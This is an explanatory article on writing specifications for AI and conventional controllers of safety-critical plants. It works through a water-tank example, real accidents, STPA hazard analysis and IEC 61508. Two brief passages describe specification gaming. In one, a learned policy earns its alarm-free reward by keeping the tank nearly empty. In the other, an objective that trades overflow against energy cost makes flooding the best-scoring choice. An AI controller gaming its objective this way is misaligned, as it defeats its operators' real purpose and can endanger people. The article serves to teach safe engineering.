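# Specifying commands and objectives for AI that controls safety-critical systems

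## Control loops, objectives and commands

A safety-critical system, such as an aircraft, car, chemical plant or waterworks, is one that can injure people if it acts wrongly. Computers have helped run these systems for decades, mostly by following rules that engineers wrote out in full. Some operators now use AI for part of the work, and it learns its rules from data or follows instructions in ordinary language. Either way, somebody has to state what the system should do, and gaps in that statement can lead to unsafe behaviour.

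CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses "specification" for the whole task of conveying to a machine-learning system what its designers want. Control and software engineers use the word more narrowly, for a statement of what the controller must do in terms of signals it can sense and act on. The narrower meaning is more useful for safety because an engineer can check such a statement.

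Governments have begun to give advice on the subject. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The risks CISA lists include process models that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes.

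### The feedback loop

Most automatic control uses a feedback loop. The physical process being controlled is called the plant. A sensor measures some quantity in the plant, and a controller compares the measurement with a target value, the setpoint, and chooses an action. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the action. The sensor then measures the plant's response, and the cycle repeats.

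A water tank shows all the parts. An AI-controlled valve lets water in at the top, and customers draw it off at the bottom.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Floor area | 10 m² |
| Inlet flow, u | 0 to 0.5 m³/s |
| Outflow, d | 0 to 0.3 m³/s |
| Water level, L | changes at the rate dL/dt = (u − d)/10 |
| Operating band | 2 to 9 m |
| Overflow | at 10 m |

The equation converts net inflow into a change in level, so a net inflow of one cubic metre, spread over ten square metres, raises the level by 0.1 m. With the inlet fully open and nobody drawing water, the level rises 0.05 m every second and takes 20 seconds to get from the top of the operating band to the rim. With the inlet shut and demand at its highest, the level falls 0.03 m every second.

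If the setpoint is 6 m, a simple controller opens the valve wider the further the reading falls below 6 m. The waterworks could instead fill the tank on a timetable without measuring the level, but the tank would overflow or run dry when demand departed from the timetable. Feedback corrects for unpredicted changes in demand, but it depends on how accurate the reading is and how soon the controller gets it.

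The standard industrial controller is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), which computes its action from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) puts these loops at the bottom layer of plant automation, where they hold critical quantities at their setpoints. Many of the learning methods in that survey keep the PID loop and tune it.

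### Objective, constraint, command

An objective is what a controller tries to achieve or maximise. For the tank, it might be to supply customers while using as little pumping energy as possible. A constraint is a condition that must hold even when breaking it would serve the objective better, such as the level staying below 10 m. A command is an instruction that arrives during operation and changes what the controller should do. For example, an operator might tell it to lower the level to 4 m and hold it there until an inspection ends.

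An objective lets a controller trade one goal against another. For example, it may be worth using a little more energy to keep the tank level steadier. But if a designer treats overflow as just another penalty to weigh against energy use, then at some electricity price the controller will score better by flooding the pump room. Designers of reward functions, the scores that learning controllers maximise, often face this problem. A constraint against overflow is not enough on its own, though, because a controller could satisfy it by never opening the inlet, which would leave customers without water.

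Commands pose a different problem because people give them after the design is finished and may not have the constraints in mind. For example, an operator who means 1.1 m may type 11. The designer has to decide beforehand whether the controller should reject the command, request confirmation, or fill the tank to 9 m and stop.

### Where the AI sits

An AI can fill at least three roles in this arrangement. It can be a learned policy that moves the actuators directly, a supervisor that picks setpoints for conventional loops, or a language-model agent that issues commands.

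ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has used a learned policy for direct control since 2022. At one distillation tower in its Yokkaichi plant, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the company and its supplier Yokogawa automated this work. The engineers built a simulator from plant data and used it to train the policy by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn a high score. For the next six months, operators read the policy's recommendations and typed in the settings they accepted. The policy then controlled the valves directly, first in a 35-day trial without a manual takeover, and has now been in routine service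 for more than four years. ENEOS says it uses about 40% less steam than manual control did.

The policy works within rule-based limits, the plant's older alarms and interlocks (automatic devices that block or stop a dangerous operation) remain active, and operators can switch the policy off. Yokogawa sponsored the article, so the figures come from interested parties. The same caution applies to a larger installation that Yokogawa (2025) announced at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned agents directly control acid gas removal. Yokogawa reports early savings of 10 to 15% in steam and solvent, and says a detailed evaluation is still under way.

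South Korea's state water company, K-water, uses AI to control a system similar to the tank. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes models that predict the level in the treated-water basin and set the opening of the inlet valves. Visitors from the American Water Works Association reported that AI runs the inlet valves and the chemical dosing at the company's Hwaseong plant (AWWA, 2025). The models run a new analysis every one to five minutes. The tank in the table is smaller and can overflow in 20 seconds, so a controller that acted once a minute could not by itself prevent an overflow.

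A supervisor works one level above the conventional control loop. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports the best recent trial, in which a learned supervisor chose the thermostat setpoint in an occupied Indiana house for a month and the heat pump's own controller did the rest. A fixed rule outside the learned part barred any setpoint below 17 °C. A cold house is a mild hazard, but the system had the same structure as a plant's, with an objective for the supervisor, a hard constraint on its choices, and a conventional loop below it.

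The supervisor used 20.9% less energy than a constant setpoint (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3%). Much of that saving came from keeping the house colder, at 18.3 °C on average against 19.9 °C. After the researchers corrected for indoor temperature, the saving fell to 8.0%. They ran the same month-long test on model predictive control, an established method that simulates the controlled system's future behaviour and picks the best plan. It saved 11.3% after the same correction. The difference between the two was not statistically significant.

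One attraction of a supervisor is that a sound conventional controller remains beneath it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings, where the learning agent recommended setpoints and handed control back to the ordinary rule-based sequence whenever none of its available actions was safe. But a supervisor can still make control worse, even when the layer beneath it is sound. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), an agent chose setpoints for PID loops with no check on its choices. It completed all 50 runs without a failure, but under every disturbance it performed worse than the same loops with unchanged setpoints.

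A language-model agent takes an instruction in ordinary language, works out a plan and issues the commands. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of one at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California that serves more than 40 experimental stations. Any interruption of the beam there typically means at least half an hour of lost time. In the paper's main example, a user wanted to know whether moving certain magnets changes the size of the beam. The user specified a range from the smallest to the largest magnet gap of the last three days, 30 steps, a 5-second pause after each new setpoint, and five measurements at 5 Hz.

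Although that command was unusually exact, the agent still had to turn "last three days" into dates and match "ID gap" and "beam size" to the right channels among the control system's more than 230,000. It then wrote a script. The facility's configuration required an operator to approve every write to the control system. Preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* points out that a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a Mars rover, so engineers cannot approve its movements one by one and must check commands before sending them. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports two drives in December 2025, of 210 and 246 m, along waypoints chosen by Anthropic's model. Before sending the drive commands, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover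 and verified over 500,000 variables.

Field evidence on learned controllers is still scarce. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) finds very few studies of real-world use in its area, and Mulayim and colleagues found only 43 days of earlier peer-reviewed trials in homes.

### From what people need to what the controller does

*Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997), by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, is the classic account of how a statement about the world connects to a statement about a machine. The machine is the computer system that engineers will build. The environment, as the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* paraphrases them, is the part of the real world relevant to the project. A requirement specifies what must be true in the environment, and Zave sums up the paper's position by calling the environment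 "the only thing" that counts for requirements.

"The tank never overflows" is a requirement in this sense. It cannot serve as a specification, because the controller has no access to the water. It receives a reading and it sends a signal to a valve. So the engineer writes a specification in those terms: whenever the reading is 9 m or more, command the inlet shut. Domain assumptions fill the gap between the two, that is, facts about the world that hold whatever the controller does. With D for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement, the scheme is

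D, S ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means that what stands on the left suffices to prove what stands on the right. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach it as the Zave–Jackson validation formula.

The proof for the tank assumes that the sensor is accurate and that the valve shuts within 10 seconds of the command. When the water reaches 9 m, the sensor reads 9 m and the controller commands the valve to shut. In the worst case, the inlet runs at its full 0.5 m³/s for the whole 10 seconds while nobody draws water. The level rises by 10 s × 0.05 m/s = 0.5 m and peaks at 9.5 m, half a metre below the rim. After that nothing flows in, so the level can only stay the same or fall.

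Without the two assumptions, the worst-case peak is 9 + e + 0.05T metres, where the sensor reads e metres too low and the valve takes T seconds to close. The requirement holds only while e + 0.05T stays below 1. A stiff valve that takes 25 seconds to close raises the peak to 10.25 m, over the rim, even with a perfect sensor. A sensor that reads 0.6 m low also makes the tank overflow when the valve still closes in 10 seconds. If the sensor sticks at 8.5 m, the controller never sends the command. In each case the tank overflows although the controller fully meets its specification, and inspecting the software would reveal no fault.

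The proof also assumes that the inlet can deliver no more than 0.5 m³/s, that no other pipe feeds the tank, and that the level started below 9 m. Few people would think to write these assumptions down, yet changes to the plant can make them false. If the waterworks fits a pump that delivers 1.2 m³/s, the level can rise 1.2 m while the valve is shutting, and the safety argument no longer holds, even though the code has not changed.

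### Verification and validation

Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, and validation is checking that the specification is the one people need. An engineer who verifies the tank controller tries to establish that it commands the inlet shut at every reading of 9 m or more, whatever else is happening. An engineer who validates the specification goes to the waterworks, times the valve, compares the sensor with a dipstick, and asks the staff whether overflow is the only thing they fear. Engineers can do much of verification mathematically, but little of validation. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of the research literature, describes validation as highly dependent on knowledge of the field.

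In the Indiana house, occupants complained of discomfort three times during the month of learned control. On two of those occasions, they were cold even though the controller had met their stated preference for that time of day, with both the setpoint and the indoor temperature at 18 °C.

### Where precision gets lost

Getting from a hazard to a valve movement takes several translations, and each can go wrong separately. The step from hazard to requirement fails when an analyst considers overflow but not pumps running dry, so nobody writes down the lower limit of 2 m. The step from intention to formula fails when an engineer who means "9 m or more" writes "equal to 9 m". The controller takes a reading once a second, so the readings can jump from 8.98 m to 9.03 m without the condition ever being true.

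A learned controller adds a further step, from the objective to the behaviour that training produces. For example, a policy that earns a point for every minute without a high-level alarm can earn every point by keeping the tank nearly empty. This behaviour satisfies the stated objective but defeats its purpose, which engineers call specification gaming.

The last step is carrying out the command. "Fill it up" could mean 9 m or 10 m, and even an exact command may not reach the equipment or may have a different effect than intended. Mulayim and colleagues encountered both failures. Their supervisor used a temperature sensor in the return air duct, while the thermostat used its own coarser sensor and often stopped the heating sooner than the supervisor's model predicted. Communication faults could also keep a new setpoint from reaching the thermostat while the log recorded the change as made,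 so a controller that kept learning from the log would learn from changes that never happened. Their remedy was to read the setpoint back from the thermostat before counting the command as carried out. On the tank, a switch that confirms the valve's position would serve the same purpose.

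## Accidents traced to faulty specifications

The overflowing tank is an invented case of a controller that meets its specification and still causes harm, but the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, has collected real ones. Its booklet *Out of control* (2003), written for people who design, make, install or use control systems, analyses 34 incidents. It describes 12 in full, including cases of fatal crushing, amputation and microwave injury, an acid spill and a drilling rig that listed, and summarises the other 22. HSE identified a primary cause and any secondary causes for each incident, then sorted the primary causes by the stage of the system's life at which the mistake arose.

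The results are from FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), a trade-press notice of the second edition. The counts in the last column are calculated from the percentages.

| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
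| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

The figure of 15 incidents out of 34 comes from a small sample. If HSE had drawn its cases at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 29% to 61%. But HSE used cases that show how "obvious defects could have been prevented", which probably favours mistakes that somebody could have caught on paper. The incidents also date from 1995 or earlier, because the 2003 edition repeats the 1995 analysis unchanged, though HSE maintains that the findings still apply.

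The study also covered only failures, so it gives the share of failures that began with a bad specification, not the chance that a bad specification leads to a failure. Estimating that chance would also require counting the badly specified systems that ran for years without hurting anyone.

There is little later evidence. *System Theoretic Framework for Assuring Safety and Dependability* (Atherton, 2005), an MIT master's thesis, reviewed several incidents at one maker of aircraft engines. In one, an engine's two control computers powered up at different moments during a start. They ordered the maximum fuel flow, which produced a brief fireball behind the engine, and the fuel valve stayed open when the pilots commanded a shutdown. This happened during tests on the aircraft, and the engineers corrected the fault before certification. But the software had already passed extensive verification,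 including engine tests on the ground. Analysis revealed about seven errors in the requirements for that part of the software. Only two were new in that version, and other factors had masked the older ones. The pilots had also operated the system in a way its designers had not foreseen, so nobody had tested for it.

Atherton's cases support HSE's finding, though they come from a single company. However, an article from the Society of Operations Engineers (SOE) reports on a later HSE analysis of 100 serious incidents and concludes that there is "almost always more than one cause". The 44% therefore depends partly on which cause an analyst chose to call primary, and the same problem arises in each accident below.

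### An alarm that measured the wrong quantity

Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer who collected accounts of industrial accidents for teaching, gives a simple example in his book *What Went Wrong?* (O'Reilly, *Chapter 33. Control*). A plant had a water supply for firefighting. If the pressure fell, an alarm sounded and staff switched to an alternative supply. One day someone shut off the supply by mistake, but the water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure, so the alarm never sounded.

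In the Zave–Jackson scheme, the requirement was that staff should know whenever the supply could not deliver water, and the specification was to sound an alarm at low pressure. The specification relied on the domain assumption that a supply unable to deliver water would have low pressure. The closed valve made that assumption false, although the instrument worked as designed.

The designers could have found the gap by writing "sound the alarm when the supply cannot deliver the flow that the hoses need". No pressure gauge can measure that, so an engineer who read the sentence would have had to find another method, such as a regular flow test or a switch on the isolation valve.

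### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. One crew member and one passenger died.

An A320 slows down on the runway with wheel brakes, thrust reversers and ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift. Reversers and spoilers are dangerous in the air, so the aircraft's logic blocks them until it detects the ground. According to Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the spoilers extend only if each main landing leg carries at least 6,300 kg, enough to compress its shock absorber, or if the wheels on both legs turn faster than 72 knots. The reversers depend only on the shock absorbers.

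Pilots who landed earlier had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind along the approach, so the crew flew about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. A storm front crossing the airport gave them an 18-knot tailwind at touchdown, above the limit of 10 knots. The pilot also banked to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels touched first.

| Seconds after first contact | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Event |
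|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | Right main wheels touch at a ground speed of 170 knots |
| 3 | 1,028 m | Nose wheels touch |
| 4 | 1,113 m | Crew has selected full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 m | Left shock absorber compresses and the logic releases spoilers and reversers |
| 11 | 1,680 m | Spoilers fully extended |
| 14 | 1,900 m | Reversers at full power |
| 31 | 2,800 m | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |
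| 34 | 2,890 m | Impact with the embankment |

The wheel brakes, which need the wheels to be turning, began to work about four seconds after the left leg compressed.

The requirement was that spoilers and reversers must not deploy in flight and must deploy promptly on the runway when the crew selects them. The specification used one definition of "on the ground" for both parts, which assumed that an aircraft on the runway soon rests firmly on both main legs. This aircraft weighed 58.9 tonnes, so its wings had to stop supporting at least a fifth of that weight before each main leg could carry 6,300 kg. At such a speed the wings kept producing lift. The spoilers could have removed that lift, but the logic prevented them from deploying until enough of it had gone. The wheel-speed condition also had to be met on both legs, and the commission thought the aircraft was probably sliding on a film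 of water from the start of its run.

In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin proposed a way of wording such rules that exposes the gap between a physical condition and what the system senses. The pilots' manual stated that the spoilers extend at "MLG [main landing gear] touch down". An analyst using Ladkin's method lists every variable in the description, identifies those that represent conditions in the outside world, and gives each a counterpart with the prefix "sensed-". The analyst then sees "touchdown" beside "sensed touchdown" and has to ask when they could differ, with a firm landing on one leg being an obvious case.

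The commission mainly blamed the crew's decisions. It found that the crew had not reacted to the excessive tailwind and could still have abandoned the landing. It listed the braking logic as a contributing factor, along with a manual that did not explain how much extra runway a faster landing needs. The embankment also stood only 90 m beyond the runway.

Still, the delay caused by the logic may have decided the outcome. The commission calculated that the aircraft would have needed about 310 m more to stop, and it had travelled 755 m between the first contact and the release of the spoilers. Comparing these distances overstates the benefit of earlier braking, because the aircraft would have begun to brake at 170 knots instead of 154. The crew had no way to override the logic. The commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency option to deploy both devices regardless of the ground conditions.

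### Mars Polar Lander, 1999

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never made contact again. It was designed to send no data during its descent, so investigators had no recording of what happened. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at the laboratory that managed the mission, concludes that the software was vulnerable to transient signals and that one of these probably made it shut down the descent engines too early.

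The lander had sensors to detect when its legs touched the ground. The legs unfolded before the engines took over from the parachute, and the jolt probably produced a brief signal like that of a touchdown. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* puts the engine shutdown at about 130 feet (40 m) above the surface and the impact at about 50 miles per hour (22 m/s). Because the legs had unfolded well before the shutdown, the software must have kept the signal and acted on it later.

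The engines had to run until the lander stood on the surface and then stop. In outline, the specification was to stop them when a leg sensor indicated touchdown, on the assumption that only the ground could trigger the sensor. A specification with explicit times would have exposed the problem: "stop the engines when a leg sensor has indicated contact continuously for a stated time, and ignore any signal from before the final metres of the descent". To choose that time, an engineer has to find out what else can trigger the sensor and for how long.

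After NASA lost another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, a team of more than 50 senior specialists drew up a fault tree, a diagram of the ways the landing could fail, which included a premature touchdown signal. The specialists then read the manufacturer Lockheed Martin's description of how the software was designed and tested, and found no cause for concern. Engineers discovered only after the lander was lost that the software did not behave as intended. This makes the accident a less pure case of faulty specification than Kletz's alarm, since the fault lay at least partly in code that did not match the engineers' intent.

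The board had "little doubt" about the cause but could not rule out others. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists other failures the board considered plausible, including a loss of control and ground too rough for the lander's design. The budget also mattered, as NASA had asked the team to land on Mars for about half the cost of its previous lander, Mars Pathfinder, and JPL left most of the technical management to the manufacturer.

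### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019

The Boeing 737 MAX entered airline service in 2017. Two of the aircraft later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. Boeing had added a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to make the aircraft feel to pilots like earlier 737s (Fortune, 2020). MCAS lowered the nose when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too large. It read that angle from a single sensor. The sensor failed in both crashes, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

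Feedback from the sensor should have stopped MCAS from repeatedly pushing the nose down. When the sensor works, each push lowers the measured angle until it no longer triggers another push. The faulty sensor kept showing a high angle after MCAS lowered the nose, so the condition for another push was still met.

The aircraft was required to handle like its predecessors without endangering the flight. The specification required MCAS to lower the nose whenever the reading was too high, and to do so again if the reading remained high. This was safe only if the reading was correct, or if pilots could recognise and overcome a false activation. Business Jet Traveler reports that a congressional investigation found Boeing was wrong to assume pilots could do this, partly because many barely knew that MCAS existed. CBS News reports that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10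 seconds to diagnose and respond to a false activation, and judged the condition "catastrophic".

A better specification might have read "MCAS may act only once each time the angle of attack rises past the limit, and one failed sensor must never make it lower the nose further than pilots can correct". To check this, an engineer would have to simulate a failed sensor and measure how pilots respond.

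According to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020), the US aviation regulator, the FAA, required MCAS to use two sensors before the aircraft could fly again. A second sensor helps, but the engineer then has to specify what the controller does when the two readings disagree. If the waterworks adds a second level sensor to its tank and shuts the inlet when either one reads 9 m or more, a sensor stuck at 8.5 m can no longer cause an overflow. But a sensor stuck at 9.2 m now keeps the inlet shut, and when customers draw the full 0.3 m³/s, the level falls from 6 m to the lower limit of 2 m in 133 seconds.

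Better wording alone might not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing employees raised both faults during development. CBS News reports that an engineer asked about repeated activation in 2016 and that another employee questioned the use of one sensor. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) blamed faulty technical assumptions, but also a lack of transparency in Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

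### Four kinds of fault

HSE's categories show when a mistake arose, but an engineer reviewing a specification needs to know what to look for. The four cases suggest classifying faults by what the specification got wrong, and each fault has a counterpart on the tank.

| Fault in the specification | Case | The same fault on the tank | Wording that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It measures a substitute for the quantity that matters | Kletz's alarm | Pressure in the outlet pipe serves as a sign that customers have water, but a closed valve can trap the pressure | "Customers can draw 0.3 m³/s" |
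| It defines a physical state by signs that sometimes fail to appear with it, or appear without it | Warsaw | The controller treats the inlet as shut 10 seconds after the command, but a stiff valve takes 25 | "No water is flowing through the inlet" |
| It leaves out how long a signal must last, or when it counts | Mars Polar Lander | A splash trips a switch at 9 m, and the controller keeps the inlet shut from then on | "The reading has been 9 m or more for the last 2 seconds" |
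| It leaves out bad readings and places no limit on repeated action | 737 MAX | The sensor sticks at 5 m, and the controller keeps adding water to reach 6 m | "If the inlet has been fully open for 20 seconds and the reading has not risen, shut it and call an operator" |

The last two wordings contain numbers that an engineer can check. Waiting 2 seconds before shutting the inlet raises the worst-case peak by 0.1 m to 9.6 m, which is still 0.4 m below the rim. Twenty seconds is long enough to reveal a stuck sensor, because even at the highest demand a fully open inlet raises the level by 0.4 m in that time.

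Careful drafting alone cannot remove these faults. Ladkin also found faults of language in the A320 manual, such as ambiguous phrases, several terms for one concept, and confusion between an action and the state it produces. An editor who knows logic can repair most of those. But finding the faults in the table requires knowing that closed valves trap pressure or that an unfolding leg can disturb a sensor. Harper, in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, makes the same point about formal methods, which express designs in mathematical logic so that engineers can prove things about them. Developers learn from these methods "how to define a system, not what system to define". Atherton proposed writing each assumption into the specification, because the engine company had kept its assumptions in separate documents.

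### How far the lesson applies to AI

None of these four devices learned its behaviour. Each did what its engineers had told it to do, though this is less clear for the Mars lander. Many people conclude that a more capable AI would not have helped, because the instructions were wrong.

The inference also holds for a learning system given the same instruction. If Airbus had trained a policy to operate the spoilers and scored it on extending them only when both legs carried 6,300 kg, better training would have made the policy wait more reliably. The aircraft would still have covered 755 m before the spoilers came out.

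A policy trained in a simulator and scored on whether it stopped the aircraft safely might learn to use other evidence. At Warsaw the radio altimeter read zero and the nose wheels were down within three seconds of the first contact. The Mars lander had a radar that measured its height above the ground. Both craft had information that contradicted the faulty conclusion, and a learned controller could in principle have used it. In Kletz's plant, trapped water and available water produced the same reading on the pressure gauge, so a controller relying on that gauge could not have learned to tell them apart.

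Scoring the result also moves the domain assumptions into the simulator, where they are less visible. The simulator must include fast landings on one leg, with a tailwind and a wet runway, or the policy will not be trained to handle them. Designers who never thought of such a landing will leave it out of the training just as they left it out of the rules. Investigators would also find the omission harder to see after an accident. The Warsaw commission could quote the exact condition that held back the spoilers, whereas a neural network spreads its equivalent over many numerical weights.

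Learned controllers can also go wrong in training even when the specification is right, and none of these accidents is an example of that. HSE's count comes from hand-written control systems, so it cannot show what share of failures in AI-controlled systems will begin with the specification.

In 2000, Harper advised engineers to remove AI from safety-critical systems where they could, to surround it with conventional interlocks where they could not, and to withdraw from the project if neither was possible. The ENEOS plant takes the second approach. But the logic that held back the A320's spoilers at Warsaw was also an interlock. Airbus had added it to prevent the spoilers from deploying dangerously in flight, but it also blocked them on the ground when they were needed. Engineers who put interlocks around a learned policy therefore have to specify the interlocks carefully too.

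## From hazards to written safety requirements

Engineers have to do a hazard analysis before they can write a requirement such as "shut the inlet at 9 m". In this example, they have to work out that the tank can overflow, that an overflow can hurt people, and that a wrong inlet command can cause an overflow.

The older methods look for failures. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers split the system into components and ask how each can fail. In a fault tree, they work back from an accident to the failures that could combine to cause it. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that such methods miss accidents in which every component works as designed. In one of their examples, a rental company on the coast of Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When a ferry carried some of these cars,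 its motion triggered the devices. Although no part of any car had failed, the ferry service stopped until tow trucks had removed the disabled cars.

The handbook describes an alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. The analyst asks which commands could put the system into a dangerous state and why a controller might give them.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

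An STPA begins with a list of losses, meaning anything that the people with a stake in the system refuse to lose. For the tank these might be injury, damage to equipment and an interrupted water supply. The analyst then lists hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions outside it. The tank has at least two:

- The water reaches the rim at 10 m (injury, damage to equipment).
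- The water falls below 2 m (damage to equipment, interrupted supply).

The brackets link each hazard to its losses. Designers need to distinguish hazards from losses because they can prevent hazards but often cannot control the other conditions that lead to a loss. The waterworks cannot guarantee that the pump room is empty when the tank overflows, but it can control the tank's level.

"The level sensor fails" does not belong on the list of hazards because it is only one cause of an overflow and would draw attention away from the others. "The tank is in an unsafe state" is too vague because it does not define "unsafe". Once a hazard is worded precisely, the analyst inverts it to get a constraint on the whole system, such as "the water must stay below 10 m".

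Next the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram showing who commands what and what information comes back. At the waterworks, an operator gives setpoints to the AI controller, the controller commands the inlet valve, and both the operator and the controller receive the level reading. Drawing the diagram can expose a flaw immediately. For example, if the operator's screen shows the command sent to the valve but not the valve's position, the operator cannot tell that the valve has stuck.

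The diagram also records each controller's process model, its internal picture of the plant. A PID controller's three tuning constants amount to assumptions about how the plant responds. A learned policy may also have a process model, but an analyst cannot read it directly.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

The analyst then looks for situations in which each command would cause a hazard. A controller may fail to give the command, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The table applies these categories to the command that opens the tank's inlet.

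| Way of being unsafe | Unsafe command on the tank | Hazard | Constraint on the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The inlet stays shut at 2.5 m while customers draw water | Water falls below 2 m | Command an inflow of at least 0.3 m³/s whenever the level is 2.5 m or less |
| Given when it does harm | The controller starts filling at 9 m or more | Overflow | Never start filling at 9 m or more |
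| Too early, too late or out of order | The controller refills the tank before an inspection has ended | Water rises while people are inside | During an inspection, command the inlet shut at 4 m or more until the operator confirms that everyone has left |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The controller goes on filling after the level reaches 9 m | Overflow | Command the inlet shut within 2 seconds of the level reaching 9 m |

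The numbers come from the tank's equation. If the valve takes 10 seconds to open as well as to close, the level drops from 2.5 m to 2.2 m at worst before the inflow matches the demand. The 2-second limit at the top gives the same 9.6 m peak as before.

The inspection row revealed a hazard missing from the original list. With the inlet fully open and no demand, the water rises 3 m in a minute, which could trap an inspector. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts who find an unsafe command with no matching hazard to add the hazard. The constraint also leads to a rule that inspectors have to stay above 4.5 m, the level the water can reach because the valve takes up to 10 seconds to shut.

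Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". This is plausible, since a command can hardly go wrong except in whether, when or how long the controller gives it, or in its amount, and they count a wrong amount as a harmful command. But the proof covers only the categories, so an analyst can still miss entries within them. An analyst who has never heard of tank inspections will put some other entry in that row, and nothing in the method will show the omission.

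### From unsafe commands to their causes

Leveson and Thomas insist that entries in the table refer to the true level, although the controller has only a reading of it. An entry such as "the controller fills the tank when it wrongly registers a low level" would mix the unsafe command with one of its causes.

In the last step, the analyst identifies causes by writing loss scenarios. In some scenarios, a controller gives an unsafe command because its hardware fails, its algorithm is wrong, another controller sends it a bad instruction, or its process model does not match the plant. In others, a safe command has no effect, for example because the valve is stiff or a second pipe feeds the tank.

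One scenario in the handbook concerns an aircraft's automatic brakes. The anti-skid system releases and reapplies the brakes, and the wheels may stop turning for a moment while the aircraft is still moving fast. The sensor correctly measures a wheel speed of zero, but the brake computer then treats the aircraft as stopped and does not brake. To prevent this, an engineer might require a second source of speed data or a minimum duration for the zero reading.

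In the tank example, one scenario for "goes on filling after 9 m" is that the sensor is stuck at 8.5 m. This scenario leads to a new requirement that a second sensor must also be able to shut the inlet. STPA therefore helps identify the domain assumptions in the Zave–Jackson scheme, because each scenario describes a way for an assumption to be false.

Analysts often get stuck when building scenarios, or list single faults such as "loss of power" without working out how several might combine. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly so that a reviewer can look for gaps.

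Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Both advocate the method, and some of the comparisons come from workshops devoted to it, so independent trials would be stronger evidence. STPA is a worst-case method that deliberately ignores probability, so it doesn't help an engineer decide whether a shut-off device that fails once in a hundred attempts is good enough.

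### What IEC 61508 requires in writing

The international standard IEC 61508 addresses that question. It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electrical, electronic and programmable systems acting correctly when danger arises. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes the standard's seven parts. Anyone claiming compliance must meet the first four, and the others offer guidance. The standard was first published in 1998, and the course text cites the 2010 edition.

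Under the standard, engineers first decide which device will carry out each safety function. The waterworks could trust the AI controller to shut the inlet at 9 m, or it could give that job to a separate trip, a simple device that detects when a limit is reached and acts. The standard then requires a written safety requirements specification. For a trip on the tank, the main entries might read as follows.

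| Entry | Content for the tank |
|---|---|
| Safety function | When the reading has been 9 m or more for 2 seconds, shut the inlet |
| Safe state | Inlet shut and water below 10 m |
| Response time | No inflow 12 seconds after the level reaches 9 m |
| Operating modes | Normal filling, inspection, sensor maintenance, restart after a power cut |
| Behaviour on a fault | The valve closes by a spring if it loses power or signal |
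| Integrity level | SIL 1, in low-demand operation |

The safe state, with the inlet shut, is safe only for a while. If customers draw the full 0.3 m³/s, the level falls from 9 m to 2 m in 233 seconds. HSE advises in its guidance on control systems that a trip should not reset itself without good reason. An operator therefore has less than four minutes to find the fault and restore the supply, and the specification must also provide for this.

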